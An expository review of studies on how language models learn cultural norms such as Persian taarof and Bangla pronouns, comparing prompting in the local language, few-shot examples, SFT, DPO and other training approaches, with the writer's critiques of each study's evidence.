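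A scenario gives a place, the roles of the two speakers and usually some background, and ends with a line addressed to the model. The model replies in its own words, and GPT-4 judges whether the reply meets the documented norm. Its verdicts matched human labels for 94 percent of 50 sampled replies.

About 70 percent of the scenarios call for taarof. For example, when a boss gets up for coffee and offers an employee some, the employee should decline at first. In the other 30 percent, taarof would be out of place. If an employee brings a traditional drink from their own culture to a meeting and offers it to the CEO, the CEO could seem disrespectful by declining. Without such cases, a model could score well by declining every offer.

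| Who answered | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 82% | 91% |
| Heritage speakers | 60% | 87% |
| Non-Iranians | 42% | 82% |
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama-3-8B and Dorna, a version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on Persian text. The 11 people in each human group answered 30 of the scenarios. Native speakers departed from the documented norm in almost a fifth of the scenarios that call for taarof, so a model that scored 100 percent would follow that norm more closely than these speakers did.

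The models did about as well as people who had never learned taarof. They tend to accept an offer straight away whether or not taarof applies, so their high scores where it is out of place don't show that they know its limits.

### The effect of asking in Persian

The standard prompts were in English and mentioned Iran. When the researchers removed the country's name, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3 scored about the same, so most of their right answers look like defaults. Llama-3-8B lost 12 points and Dorna lost 5, so these two had relied partly on the name.

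Translating the scenarios into Persian made a much bigger difference. On the scenarios that call for taarof, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 37 to 69 percent. GPT-4o gained 33 points and Claude 3.5 Haiku 25, while Llama-3-8B and Dorna gained 13 and 11. The larger models must have had knowledge of taarof that the words "in Iran" didn't bring out.

One possible reason is that Persian text contains many conversations in which people decline and insist, so a model working in Persian can follow the usual pattern, while in English the usual reply to a generous offer is "thank you". Whatever the reason, much of these models' failure in English came from not using what they had learned, and changing the prompt fixed much of it without any training.

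### Polite answers that break the norm

The wrong answers were rarely rude. Polite Guard, a classifier from Intel, rated 84 percent of Llama-3-8B's answers as polite or somewhat polite, but only 42 percent met the expectations of taarof. When a colleague offered to share lunch, the model thanked him, said it would love some and asked what he had. A developer who tests only for politeness would miss this mistake.

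All five models did best on gifts. Gohari Sadr and colleagues suggest that this is because refusing a gift at first is also part of Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette, so the training text probably describes it more often. The models did worst on making requests, where taarof calls for hesitation, and on compliments, where it calls for modesty. DeepSeek V3 got 64 percent of the payment scenarios right but struggled with requests, while Claude 3.5 Haiku did well on scenarios about who should sit or enter first.

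The models sometimes gave the right answer for the wrong reason. The researchers wrote 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in gender. GPT-4o met the norm in 44 percent of cases when the other speaker was a woman and 31 percent when it was a man. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 46 and 33 percent. When a female friend offered to pay for dinner, GPT-4o refused because it was customary for the man to pay. Taarof does require a refusal here, but it does so whatever the friend's gender. Some non-Iranian participants reasoned in the same way as GPT-4o.

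### Twelve examples, SFT and DPO

Gohari Sadr and colleagues then tried to teach taarof to Llama-3-8B. They set aside 105 scenarios for testing, 78 of which call for taarof, and kept all versions of a scenario together in either the training set or the test set. They built 532 training instances from the other 345 scenarios. These included answers from all five models, labelled as appropriate or inappropriate, and good and bad answers that GPT-4 wrote and the researchers filtered by hand.

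They used this data for SFT and, separately, for DPO. They also tried a prompt with 12 examples, one for each topic.

| Method | Right where taarof is expected (of 78) | Right where it is out of place (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29 (37%) | 17 (63%) |
| 12 examples in the prompt | 45 (58%) | not reported |
| SFT | 46 (59%) | 21 (78%) |
| DPO | 62 (79%) | 19 (70%) |

The counts are calculated from the paper's percentages. The count for the 12 examples assumes the same 78 test scenarios, which the identical starting score suggests.

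SFT on 532 instances produced one more correct response than a prompt with 12 examples. DPO produced 17 more than the prompt, which brought it close to the native speakers' 82 percent. Gohari Sadr and colleagues conclude that examples activate partial knowledge but that fine-tuning, especially DPO, is still essential for the subtler parts of taarof. The case for training depends on the DPO results, because the SFT results don't support it.

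DPO's lead is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. The 78 scenarios are variations on about 26 situations, so a model that handles one situation correctly will often get three answers right. DPO also scored higher on the test scenarios than on the ones it had trained on, where it met the norm only 68 percent of the time. Models seldom do better on new material than on material they trained on, and the untrained model scored about the same on both sets. The test score therefore probably includes some luck, and DPO's true rate may be nearer 70 percent than 80. DPO would still beat the other two methods, but by about 10 points instead of 20.

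SFT might have generalised better with a shorter run. It reached 94 percent on the training scenarios that call for taarof but only 59 percent on the new ones, so it seems to have memorised many of the answers. Several of its published answers also contain "i" in lower case for "I", which the untrained model's didn't, so it apparently picked up quirks of the training text along with the custom. The SFT run went through the data ten times and the DPO run only three, with different software and settings. However, SFT also trailed the few-shot methods in Almheiri and colleagues' study of Arab culture.

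The experiment tested each method with only one amount of data, so it doesn't show whether DPO would have done as well with 50 instances, or whether it would have outperformed the native speakers with 5,000. The methods also differed in both the amount of data and the use of training, since the prompt had 12 examples and no training, while DPO trained on 532 instances. A prompt with 100 examples might have closed much of the gap.

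These results come from one model with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B. Asking in Persian helped DeepSeek V3 more than the 12 examples helped Llama-3-8B. Larger models given both Persian prompts and examples might have matched the native speakers without training, but the researchers didn't try this combination.

### Why contrasting pairs might help

DPO's advantage may come from comparing two answers instead of copying one. For each pair, DPO minimises

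−log σ( β [ (log p(better) − log p₀(better)) − (log p(worse) − log p₀(worse)) ] )

where p is the probability that the model now gives an answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before training, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The expression in square brackets is how much more the better answer has gained than the worse one.

In an invented pair of replies to the taxi driver, the better one is "That's very kind, but please let me pay" and the worse one is "That's very kind, thank you so much". The first three words are the same, so any change in their probability affects both replies equally and cancels out. Only the later words, where one passenger insists on paying and the other accepts the offer, affect the result. SFT would also train the model to write "That's very kind", which it could already do.

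Real pairs don't overlap so neatly, but if both answers are fluent, warm and about the right length, the main consistent difference between them is still whether they follow the norm. With SFT, a model can reduce its error by copying the targets' tone or wording, as the lower-case "i" suggests it did.

The worse answers also came partly from the models themselves. Llama-3-8B's typical mistake was to accept immediately, and DPO lowered the probability of that reply relative to the better one. SFT raises the probability of a good answer, which necessarily lowers the probability of others, but its training data doesn't mark immediate acceptance as the answer that should become less likely.

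Pairs can also teach a model when not to apply a norm. In the scenarios where taarof is out of place, the better answer is the direct one, so a model that learned to refuse everything would get those pairs wrong. The DPO-trained model's scores on these scenarios hardly changed, from 17 to 19 of 27 in the test set and from 97 to 96 of 112 in the training set, so it evidently learned more than a reflex to refuse. By comparison, the model that He and colleagues trained only on hidden taboos lost accuracy on direct questions.

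No experiment has tested this explanation. A simple check would be to repeat the DPO run with worse answers that are merely rude or off-topic. If the gain depends on the contrast with the model's usual mistake, it should shrink.

Another complication is that GPT-4 both wrote some of the training answers and judged the test, so DPO may partly have trained the model to produce answers that GPT-4 rates highly. In one published example, friends are buying popcorn at a cinema, and the DPO model's response is to insist on paying because the other person is "a guest in our home". GPT-4 accepted this. Insisting on paying is right, but the stated reason doesn't fit a cinema.

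### Six features of a hard norm

Taarof has several features that could make a norm hard to learn from a few examples.

| Feature | Example from taarof |
|---|---|
| The words differ from the intent | The driver offers a free ride but expects the fare |
| The norm conflicts with the model's default | A footballer should play down praise for the winning goal, but the model says thank you |
| It depends on rank | A student leaves the better chair to the professor |
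| It has several stages | A guest declines chocolate at first, then takes a piece when the host won't give up |
| Few texts describe it | Some types come from academic papers and doctoral theses |
| It has limits | A student shouldn't refuse to taste a cake when the cooking instructor wants feedback |

A list drawn from a single custom may reflect quirks of that custom. Studies of politeness in other languages can only partly test such a list, because they mostly show where models go wrong and contain little about whether examples or training would help.

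### Rank and the default

Bangla has three words for "you". *Apni* is formal and suits elders, authority figures and strangers. *Tumi* suits peers, and *tui* suits close friends, siblings and children. *BanglaSocialBench* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on which pronoun a speaker should use in 590 Bangla scenarios, without giving them any examples. The models were from 2024 and 2025 and ranged from Llama-3-8B to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.

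Most of the models were too formal far more often than too familiar. Their mistakes were concentrated in informal settings and in cases where an older person spoke to a younger one. They did comparatively well when a younger person spoke to an elder.

The models' errors seem to come from defaulting to the formal pronoun *apni*, which is right for elders, rather than from the norm's dependence on rank. They went wrong mainly where rank calls for a different pronoun. If dependence on rank were the difficulty, they should have gone wrong with elders too.

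With taarof, models err the other way and are too direct by default. Because the mistake differs between norms, no single set of examples could correct them all. Developers have to find out which mistake a model makes with a given norm before they can write preference pairs to correct it. Sijan and colleagues propose using DPO for Bangla, with pairs built from the errors they found, but they haven't tested this.

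Complicated rules seem to be less of an obstacle. Bangla has different words for a father's brother (*chacha*) and a mother's brother (*mama*), and Sijan and colleagues wrote 345 puzzles in which a model must work out the right term from a chain of relatives. Llama-3-8B scored 32 percent, not much better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 92 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 89 percent, with no examples or special training. A strong model that has learned the terms can apply them step by step, because the family tree determines the answer.

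The models did worse when kinship terms also depended on religion. Muslim and Hindu families use some different terms, and several models tended to use the Muslim ones for Hindu speakers. About nine in ten people in Bangladesh are Muslim, so using the majority's terms looks like another default.

There is less evidence from other languages, but it mostly fits. Farhansyah, Darmawan and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Understand Honorific Systems in Javanese?*, found that models struggled with most Javanese honorific levels and favoured certain ones. Park, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Too Polite to be Human*, compared models with Korean speakers in conversations that varied in hierarchy and intimacy. Most models showed more empathy than people did, and neither larger size nor fine-tuning on Korean consistently helped.

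That last finding matches the result for Dorna, which had extra training on Persian but did no better on taarof than the model it came from. More text in a language apparently doesn't correct a model's default if little of that text shows people following the norm in conversation. DPO, by contrast, used 532 instances that were all about taarof.

Even after that training, the model kept some of its defaults. When a grandfather asks where the family should go on holiday, a grandson should hold back at first and let others decide. The DPO model instead suggested the Caspian Sea or Persepolis. Several other published failures involve keeping an opinion or preference to oneself. Holding back may be especially hard for a chatbot, since nearly all of its training rewards it for answering the question.

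### Honorifics as a simpler case

Some politeness norms need less effort than this. Braun (2026), in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, tested TinySwallow, a Japanese model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 56 pairs of scenarios that call for different honorific forms. Without any examples, the model's preferred form changed with the scenario in 93 percent of the pairs. This suggests that even a small model can respond to the relationship between two speakers. It is weaker evidence that the model chose the right form, because the reported accuracy on the same items was only 55 and 34 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the 93 percent.

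Honorifics are also easy to check with a program. Korean has two polite speech levels, *haeyo* and *hapsyo*, which differ in their verb endings. *LoCar* (2026), a study of voice assistants in cars, found that model judges often confused the two. With a program added to inspect the ending of each sentence, agreement with human labels rose from 0.69 to 0.94.

When a norm shows up in fixed word endings like this, a developer can state the rule in the prompt and use a program to reject any output that breaks it. The developer still has to decide which level suits which driver, but enforcing that choice requires no training. Such a program could not check whether a passenger has insisted convincingly enough on paying.

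Japanese also has indirect refusals, such as trailing off after *chotto* ("a little…"), which are closer to taarof because the speaker never says no. Braun tested these too, and the model's preference changed with the scenario in only 43 percent of pairs. Braun attributes this to the test items, because the indirect answers were longer than the direct ones and the scenarios differed in more than politeness. So the result doesn't show whether these refusals are hard for models.

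### When the words differ from the intent

The closest Chinese study, *The Mask of Civility* (Zhang, Xiang and Liu, 2026), is about polite words that hide an insult. For example, when a friend arrives late at a barbecue restaurant, someone says that it is a great mark of respect for such a busy man to come. In the study, six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, sorted 100 Chinese dialogues into polite, impolite and mock-polite.

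Without help, the models were right 72 to 86 percent of the time, so a mismatch between words and intent doesn't usually make them fail. The six models averaged about 81 percent both with no help and with three examples. The examples raised the two Qwen models by 9 points each but lowered GPT-5.1 from 81 to 70 percent. Definitions of the three categories brought the average to 83 percent, and definitions with examples to 86 percent. Differences of a few points mean little with only 100 dialogues, but definitions with examples also gave the most consistent scores across models, from 83 to 88 percent.

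Three examples may have been too few to show what the category covers. A definition states the feature that matters, here the clash between polite words and an impolite meaning. Wang, Zhu and Sang's small gain from replacing survey examples with rules is consistent with this. For taarof, this suggests putting a short explanation of the custom before the 12 examples, a simple experiment that Gohari Sadr and colleagues didn't run.

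However, classifying dialogues is easier than taking part in them. Having "mock-polite" as one of three options gives a model a reason to look for a hidden meaning, but a model replying as the taxi passenger gets no such hint. The five models might have done much better on TaarofBench if they had been asked whether the driver was sincere.

### Stages and sparse description

TaarofBench provides little evidence on norms with several stages. Each scenario asks for a single reply. It sorts the scenarios by whether the model has to start an exchange, recognise one or return a courtesy, but doesn't report accuracy for each group. A few scenarios do describe earlier turns. In one, a host has offered chocolate several times and says, "I won't take no for an answer." The guest should now accept out of respect, even if they don't intend to eat it. One non-Iranian participant instead objected that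 they had already said no.

A model that has learned to decline offers would make the same mistake. None of these studies trained a model on complete exchanges, so they don't show whether having several stages makes a norm harder to learn from a few examples.

The evidence that sparse description causes the models' failures is mixed. Their success with gifts suggests that they do better on customs that many cultures share and many texts describe. Compliments fit this explanation less well, because playing down praise is also common in China and Japan, and guides to those countries often mention it. The models' tendency to thank people for compliments seems to explain their poor results better. Sijan and colleagues suspect that formal writing dominates the Bangla text that models learn from, which would explain the overuse of *apni*. If so, sparse description and the models' defaults are partly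 the same problem, because a model tends to default to whatever is most common in its training text.

Of the features tested so far, conflict with the model's default behavior has the best support as a sign that a norm needs training. It accounts for the errors with rank in Bangla and compliments in Persian, and it gives DPO a clear mistake to train against. Whether such a norm needs training also depends on how easily a prompt can shift the default. On TaarofBench, changing the prompt's language shifted the larger models' defaults considerably.

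### Where a norm stops applying

A norm can be limited in whom it binds and in when it applies to them. Liang and colleagues tested the first limit with ScopeBench, which contains 2,348 customs from 49 countries and 975 norms meant to hold everywhere, such as the ban on torture. None of the 21 models tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, classified more than 8 percent of the local customs as universal.

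Models seem able to recognise that a custom is local without being able to identify exactly where it holds. Excluding the model that refused the task, they failed to correct 4 to 17 percent of statements that presented a local custom as binding on everyone, but 44 to 71 percent of statements that attributed a custom to a neighbouring country.

Some of the answers counted as errors may be correct, because neighbouring countries share many customs. For example, ScopeBench assigns to China the norm that diners must not stand chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice. The norm also holds in Japan, so a model that accepts it for Japan would be correct but marked wrong. On a multiple-choice version of the benchmark, human annotators picked the wrong country for 12 percent of the local customs.

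Identifying a norm's scope correctly also didn't ensure that models acted on it. Six models from the Llama and Mistral families correctly classified at least 97 percent of the norms as local or universal, yet each went along with 40 to 42 percent of the misleading statements. Across the 21 models, classification accuracy was almost uncorrelated with behaviour (0.09). Training a model to label norms correctly would therefore probably do little to improve its advice.

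ScopeBench doesn't test when a norm applies within a culture, which for taarof is the harder question. Even at an Iranian meeting where everyone follows the custom, it is wrong to decline a colleague's traditional tea. A few examples in a prompt seem most likely to cause trouble here, because if most of them show someone declining, a model may simply learn to decline. Gohari Sadr and colleagues report results with their 12 examples for the scenarios that call for taarof, but not for the 27 where it is out of place. With the prompt, the model may have got some of the 16 additional scenarios right by declining more often, and so also refused drinks, cakes and souvenirs that it should have accepted.

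## What training data adds cultural knowledge, and how much is needed?

The 532 taarof instances all teach one custom, and researchers still had to filter many of them by hand. Developers who want a model to know thousands of customs can't easily repeat that work for each one. Using cultural material already in their general training data would take much less effort. *The Culture Funnel*, a study from Cohere Labs, measured how much of that material there is.

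### How much of the data is cultural

The researchers used a language model, Command-A, to sort 5.6 million items from ten public datasets. For each item, the model chose a subject area, the user's goal, a country and a cultural label. There are separate cultural labels for facts about food or holidays, for attitudes and values, for conduct in particular situations (such as a formal email to a boss in Korea), for stereotypes and for anything else with a cultural element.

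| Dataset | Training stage | Items with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference training | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Training to reason | 0.8% |

The paper describes a consistent decline from one training stage to the next, but cultural items make up a larger share of the preference data than of the fine-tuning data. The preference data do contain far fewer cultural items, about 11,000 compared with 180,000.

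Much of the drop in cultural share after pretraining comes from the choice of subjects. Mathematics accounts for less than 0.1 percent of CulturaX documents, 42 percent of Dolci items and 89 percent of OpenThoughts. The cultural share also falls within subjects, for example from 88 percent in CulturaX to 49 percent in Dolci for the humanities and arts.

The method probably exaggerates the drop. Command-A processed whole documents from CulturaX but only the users' prompts from the later stages, and a long web page is more likely to mention a festival than a one-line question is. The CulturaX sample also included about 10,000 documents from each language other than English, however rare the language is online.

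"Cultural" is also a broad label here, covering a calculation of wedding costs in rupees and 95 percent of translation requests. Human annotators disagreed about how to apply it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they agreed with one another at 0.24 to 0.57, depending on the language, and Command-A agreed with the majority of them at 0.11 to 0.61. Facts and general references make up most of the cultural items in every dataset, so examples of how to behave must be much scarcer than the 12 percent figure for Dolci.

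Dolci has far fewer cultural items than CulturaX, but the paper describes them as more geographically diverse. In both datasets, a few countries account for a disproportionate number of these items, with India first. Adding more languages to a dataset kept bringing in new countries but soon stopped raising the share of cultural items.

### Training on the cultural items alone

If fine-tuning data contain too few cultural examples, one remedy is to train a model further on only those examples. The researchers tried this with Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual assistant with 3.35 billion parameters. They translated about 50,000 Dolci prompts into 66 other languages, producing 3.1 million examples, and kept the 474,800 (15 percent) that had a cultural label.

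The extra training hardly helped. Accuracy rose by 0.2 points on NormAd, which asks whether someone's behaviour in a short story is acceptable in a given country. It fell by 0.8 points on BLEnD, a test of everyday cultural knowledge, and by 5.0 points on a mathematics test. The paper reports four gains on NormAd, of which 0.2 points is the lowest; the gain was 3.4 points when the questions were in English and the model answered without reasoning first. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

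This is weaker evidence against cultural data than the size of the training set suggests. Fifteen percent of 50,000 prompts is about 7,500, so the 474,800 examples are mostly the same few thousand requests in dozens of languages. The paper notes that translation adds no cultural diversity and suggests that data written or curated for the purpose may work better than data filtered from a general set.

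### Cultural markers

The researchers had more success when they kept all 3.1 million examples and added the labels after each prompt and again at the start of each answer. For the email to the Korean boss, the labels would identify the task as help with writing, the topic as conduct in a situation, and the country as Korea.

The researchers removed all the markers from the prompt in half of the examples and dropped individual markers at random in the rest, so the model had to learn to produce markers that the prompt didn't supply. They trained the base version of Tiny Aya this way and compared it with the same model trained on the same examples without markers. The table shows accuracy on NormAd.

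| How the model answered | Without markers | With markers |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, in several languages | 65.4% | 73.4% |
| Directly, in English | 72.6% | 75.4% |
| After reasoning, in several languages | 68.6% | 64.7% |
| After reasoning, in English | 70.6% | 66.9% |

The paper's main result is the 8-point gain in the first row. Markers also raised accuracy by 6.0 points on a test of social bias and by 2.3 points on general knowledge, but did not change accuracy on mathematics. Accuracy fell by 1.0 point on BLEnD, the test that depends most on cultural facts.

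Both models trained on the same examples, and the markers added little information about any country, so the marked version probably got better at using what it had already learned. Writing "Korea" before the answer makes the model identify the relevant culture first, much like the instruction that helped models choose the right units of measurement in Miao and colleagues' study. That would explain why markers help when the model answers directly. When the model reasons, it can already consider the country before answering, so the marker should help less, but this doesn't explain why markers lower the score in that case.

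Some of the benefit of markers may have nothing to do with culture. When trained only on English data, the model without markers scored between 46 and 49 percent in every region of the world when it answered English questions directly. These uniform scores suggest that it gave nearly every question the same answer. Adding markers raised the overall score to 64 percent, perhaps mainly because the model's answers became more varied.

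### Fine-tuning for one region

Several developers have built models for a particular country by fine-tuning a general model on text in that country's languages. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) tested six models built for India and six general ones. Four of the Indian models have a general counterpart in the study, so comparing each pair shows what the regional training changed. The table gives accuracy on 46 CulturalBench questions about India and 20 about the United States.

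| General model → Indian model | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B → Gajendra-7B | 57 → 45% | 69 → 59% |
| Llama-2-7B → Airavata-7B | 57 → 52% | 69 → 70% |
| Gemma-7B → Aryabhatta-8B | 50 → 53% | 82 → 74% |
| Mistral-3.1-24B → Sarvam-M-24B | 81 → 79% | 92 → 87% |

Only Aryabhatta improved on the questions about India. The paper marks all four changes on these questions as statistically significant, but its tests seem to treat a model's 120 answers to the same question as independent evidence. With 46 questions, a change of 2 or 3 points amounts to about one question. It is safer to conclude that regional training didn't add much knowledge of India than that it usually removed some.

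Sarvam-M answered 35 percent of NormAd's questions about India correctly, compared with 61 percent for Mistral. In one story, a guest passes the salt with only her left hand, which many people in India consider disrespectful. Mistral labeled this unacceptable, but Sarvam-M labeled it acceptable. Sarvam-M scored 4 points higher than Mistral on American norms, so it hadn't just become worse at answering questions. A general decline is more plausible for Gajendra and Airavata, which stayed near chance for both countries even when the prompt stated the rule.

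Agarwal and colleagues blame the training data. Developers of several Indian models machine-translated English instructions into Hindi and added only small amounts of original Hindi text, such as 6,000 how-to articles. A model can learn Hindi vocabulary from a translated request for a barbecue recipe, but nothing about Indian cooking. This explanation is reasonable and fits the case of Dorna, whose extra Persian text didn't help it with taarof. However, the study compared finished models and didn't vary their training data, so it can't show that original text would have worked.

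It also found signs that Sarvam-M had learned more about India than its default suggestions reflected. In a writing experiment with 115 Indian participants, 92 percent of the model's first suggestions for foods and public figures were not Indian. When the prompt said that the user was Indian, all of its first suggestions were Indian. The descriptions remained generic, with phrases such as "contentment in every bite", and lacked the detail that an Indian writer would likely add.

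### Survey answers and stories

Text about a culture can also differ in how closely it resembles the task. Many developers train models on answers from the World Values Survey. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared these answers, as training data, with Wikipedia articles on each culture and with norms and stories from NormAd. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and trained a separate adapter, a small set of added weights, for each of ten cultures.

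In the test, models classified texts in each culture's language, mostly as offensive or not. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of offensive texts a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 40.4 | 49.1 |
| Survey | 29.6 | 39.2 | 48.1 |
| Wikipedia | 35.4 | 36.7 | 44.2 |
| NormAd | 38.4 | 37.1 | 48.3 |
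| Survey and NormAd | 40.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 |
| All three | 38.2 | 37.9 | 44.1 |

Training on survey answers alone improved none of the models. Adding NormAd raised Llama's score by 11 points, but no combination improved Gemma or Qwen over the original models. The NormAd sets were small, from 27 items for Korean culture to 239 for Arab culture.

Even Llama's gain came partly from following instructions better. After training on the survey and NormAd, its share of invalid answers, such as repeating the text instead of classifying it, fell from 21 percent to 9 percent. But when the researchers trained on NormAd alone and tested general knowledge, invalid answers rose to 72 percent for Llama and 83 percent for Gemma. The models had apparently learned the format of the NormAd items so thoroughly that they no longer answered in the format the test required.

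Adilazuarda and colleagues also wanted to know whether each adapter had learned something particular to its culture. They measured this with a "cultural distinctiveness" score:

D = average over cultures of [ score of the culture's own adapter ÷ best score of any adapter on that culture ]

If the Korean adapter scores 30 on Korean texts and the Greek adapter scores 40, Korea contributes 0.75 to D. D is 1 when every culture's own adapter is the best one. With survey data alone, Llama's D was 0.76, and the adapter for Spanish-speaking cultures did best on eight of the ten cultures. With the survey and NormAd together, D rose to 0.89 for Llama and rose slightly for the other two models.

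The paper concludes that stories preserve the differences between cultures better than surveys do. The score, D, is a poor measure of this because it is also a perfect 1 when all the adapters are identical, as ten copies of an untrained model would be. Qwen's high values, up to 0.94, may therefore mean only that training barely changed the model.

*Aligned but Flattened* (2026) found that cultural fine-tuning brought several models' answers 1.7 to 11.9 points closer to those of the target groups, but made the models' answers much less diverse. The paper suggests that the models moved toward one dominant pattern of response rather than gaining a more nuanced understanding. A model that gives every user the majority's view could score well on average and still misrepresent much of a country.

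The strongest argument for stories is that they show a norm being applied, whereas with a survey answer the model has to infer what the value implies. This test can't confirm that argument, because recognising an insult is a different skill from knowing how to behave at dinner. Some of the Arabic, Chinese and Turkish test sets measure spam detection.

### Half-known facts

Most of these gains look more like better use of existing knowledge than new knowledge. A study of biomedical codes offers a possible reason. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to match medical terms with their identifiers in a standard catalogue, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia (a loss of coordination). These codes aren't norms, so the study applies to culture only by analogy.

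Before training, the researchers asked the model for each identifier 50 times, with some randomness in its answers. If it was right at least once, they counted the fact as latent knowledge. They then trained the model on 800 facts, each worded five ways, for 20 passes through the data.

The model got 2.8 percent of the identifiers right at the start and 72 percent at the end. It learned 98 percent of the facts for which it had latent knowledge and 70 percent of the others. The difference in speed was larger, with facts with latent knowledge taking an average of 2.9 passes through the data (about 15 presentations) and the others taking 11.4 (about 57). Latent knowledge remained a strong predictor after the researchers controlled for how often the terms and codes appear in medical articles and databases.

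This may be because fine-tuning works by raising the logarithm of the right answer's probability. Suppose the model needs a probability of 0.5 to give an answer reliably. The logarithm then has to rise by ln 10, or about 2.3, for a half-known fact that starts at 0.05, but by ln 500,000, or about 13.1, for a fact that starts at one in a million. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi offer a similar explanation, that latent knowledge narrows the model's search to a few likely codes, but they call it speculative because they didn't examine the model's internal workings.

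Testing a model with 50 attempts can also misclassify weakly stored facts as missing. If the right answer has a 2 percent probability, the chance that it appears at least once in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 percent. About a third of such facts would therefore be counted as missing, so the true difference between weakly stored and missing facts may be larger than the study found.

Training on some facts did little to teach the model others. In a second experiment, the model learned 400 identifiers from another catalogue, and the researchers tested it on 379 others that it had got wrong and was never trained on. It got only 22 of these (5.8 percent) right at any point, mostly ones for which it already had latent knowledge. Training also damaged existing knowledge. Of 43 identifiers that the model had known beforehand, it got 24 wrong at least once during training, though the risk was much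 lower for those in the training set. Sarvam-M may have lost knowledge in a similar way, since its training seems to have included little about the Indian norms that Mistral already handled correctly.

If norms behave like these codes, developers could find out which ones need the most data with little effort, by asking a model the same question 50 times and checking whether the right custom appears in any of the answers. A norm that appears occasionally should need few examples, and one that never appears should need many, in varied wordings.

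But norms are less arbitrary than codes. A model can often predict a Finnish custom from a Swedish one, but it can't work out the identifier for ataxia from other identifiers. That should make generalisation easier for norms, and may help explain why Arif and colleagues' models improved on countries they hadn't trained on. Fine-grained norms also have more parts to learn, so a model may have partly learned that Iranians decline offers but learned nothing about when they stop declining.

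### A separate model that writes the norm

*NORMCRAFT* trains one model, the generator, to state the norms that apply to a situation, whereas most cultural fine-tuning teaches a model to give good answers and leaves it to learn the norms behind them indirectly. A second model, the responder, reads the generator's norms along with the user's question and writes the answer. The responder needs no training, so one generator can serve many responders.

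The training set has only 1,290 examples, built from 610 norms across 124 countries and regions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned each norm into one or more short scenarios. For the Finnish custom of taking off one's shoes, a scenario might show a guest about to enter, a guest in socks or a guest walking in with boots on. The generator has to write the same norm for each, so it can't just describe what people in the scenario do. In 610 of the examples, someone breaks the norm, and in most of these the target also explains how the behaviour conflicts with it.

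In the main experiment, the generator was Qwen3.5-9B and the responder was Qwen3.5-4B. The researchers used two sets of cultural questions, SafeWorld and CultureBank. A model judge extracted the claims about norms from each answer and compared them with reference norms. Coverage is the share of answers with at least one matching claim, and faithfulness is the average share of an answer's claims that match.

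| Who writes the norms | SafeWorld coverage | SafeWorld faithfulness | CultureBank coverage | CultureBank faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 52.4% | 31.7% | 81.3% | 17.2% |
| Nobody, but the responder has had SFT | 58.8% | 39.1% | 78.7% | 34.9% |
| Untrained generator | 72.7% | 43.4% | 67.7% | 18.6% |
| Untrained generator with three examples | 74.1% | 49.3% | 74.9% | 23.7% |
| Trained generator | 76.8% | 53.2% | 81.6% | 28.1% |

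On SafeWorld, *NORMCRAFT* beat supervised fine-tuning of the responder by 18.0 points in coverage and 14.1 in faithfulness, but on CultureBank it scored 6.8 points lower than that method in faithfulness. On multiple-choice questions about social studies, it scored 97.7 percent, compared with 94.0 percent for the responder alone and 83.5 percent for the responder fine-tuned on written answers.

Most of the 18-point lead comes from adding a larger model and a separate step for thinking about norms, not from the training data. With an untrained generator, the system already beat the fine-tuned responder by 13.9 points. Training the generator on the 1,290 examples added another 4.1 points, but it scored only 2.7 points higher than an untrained generator with three examples in its prompt. When two people marked the answers to 50 SafeWorld questions, the untrained generator with three examples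 scored slightly higher than the trained one, though the difference was well within the margin of error. An untrained Claude Opus 5.5 reached 84.3 percent coverage as the generator, higher than any of the Qwen generators.

The training helped more on CultureBank than on SafeWorld, partly because it made the output usable. The smallest generator, with 0.8 billion parameters, rose from 28 to 77 percent coverage on CultureBank but stayed at 63.1 percent on SafeWorld. When a generator produces invalid output, the system scores zero on CultureBank, while on SafeWorld the responder answers without the generator's help. So the small model probably learned to write norms in the required format more than it learned new norms.

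The norms in the training set were also of little use by themselves. When the researchers gave the responder the three most relevant items retrieved from the training data, SafeWorld coverage fell slightly, to between 49 and 51 percent. The generator's main gain from training was therefore more likely practice in working out which norm a situation involves, using knowledge from pretraining, than facts that happened to answer the test questions.

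### The missing experiment on quantity

None of this evidence shows how many training examples are enough. No study appears to have varied the number of examples separately for different types of norm, such as simple prohibitions and norms that depend on rank or timing. *The Culture Funnel* acknowledges that nobody knows how much cultural data a model needs.

None of the nearest experiments varies the number of training examples for each type of norm. Wang and colleagues varied how many norms from the values survey they put in the prompt. Adding more steadily helped in some tests, but in others two of the three models did best with three norms. *NormViz* (2026) trained image-reading models on 64,288 examples and varied the balance between behaviour to follow and behaviour to avoid. Almheiri and colleagues compared 12 examples with 100, but the comparison covered all their topics together.

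Developers choose very different amounts of training data. *CulFiT* (2025) used 45,484 question-and-answer pairs for supervised fine-tuning and 16,334 preference pairs for DPO, about a hundred times as much material as the taarof study. Many of the researchers, including Arif and colleagues and Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, trained only a small set of added weights and left the original model unchanged. They didn't compare this with training all the weights, which might add more knowledge or cause more forgetting.

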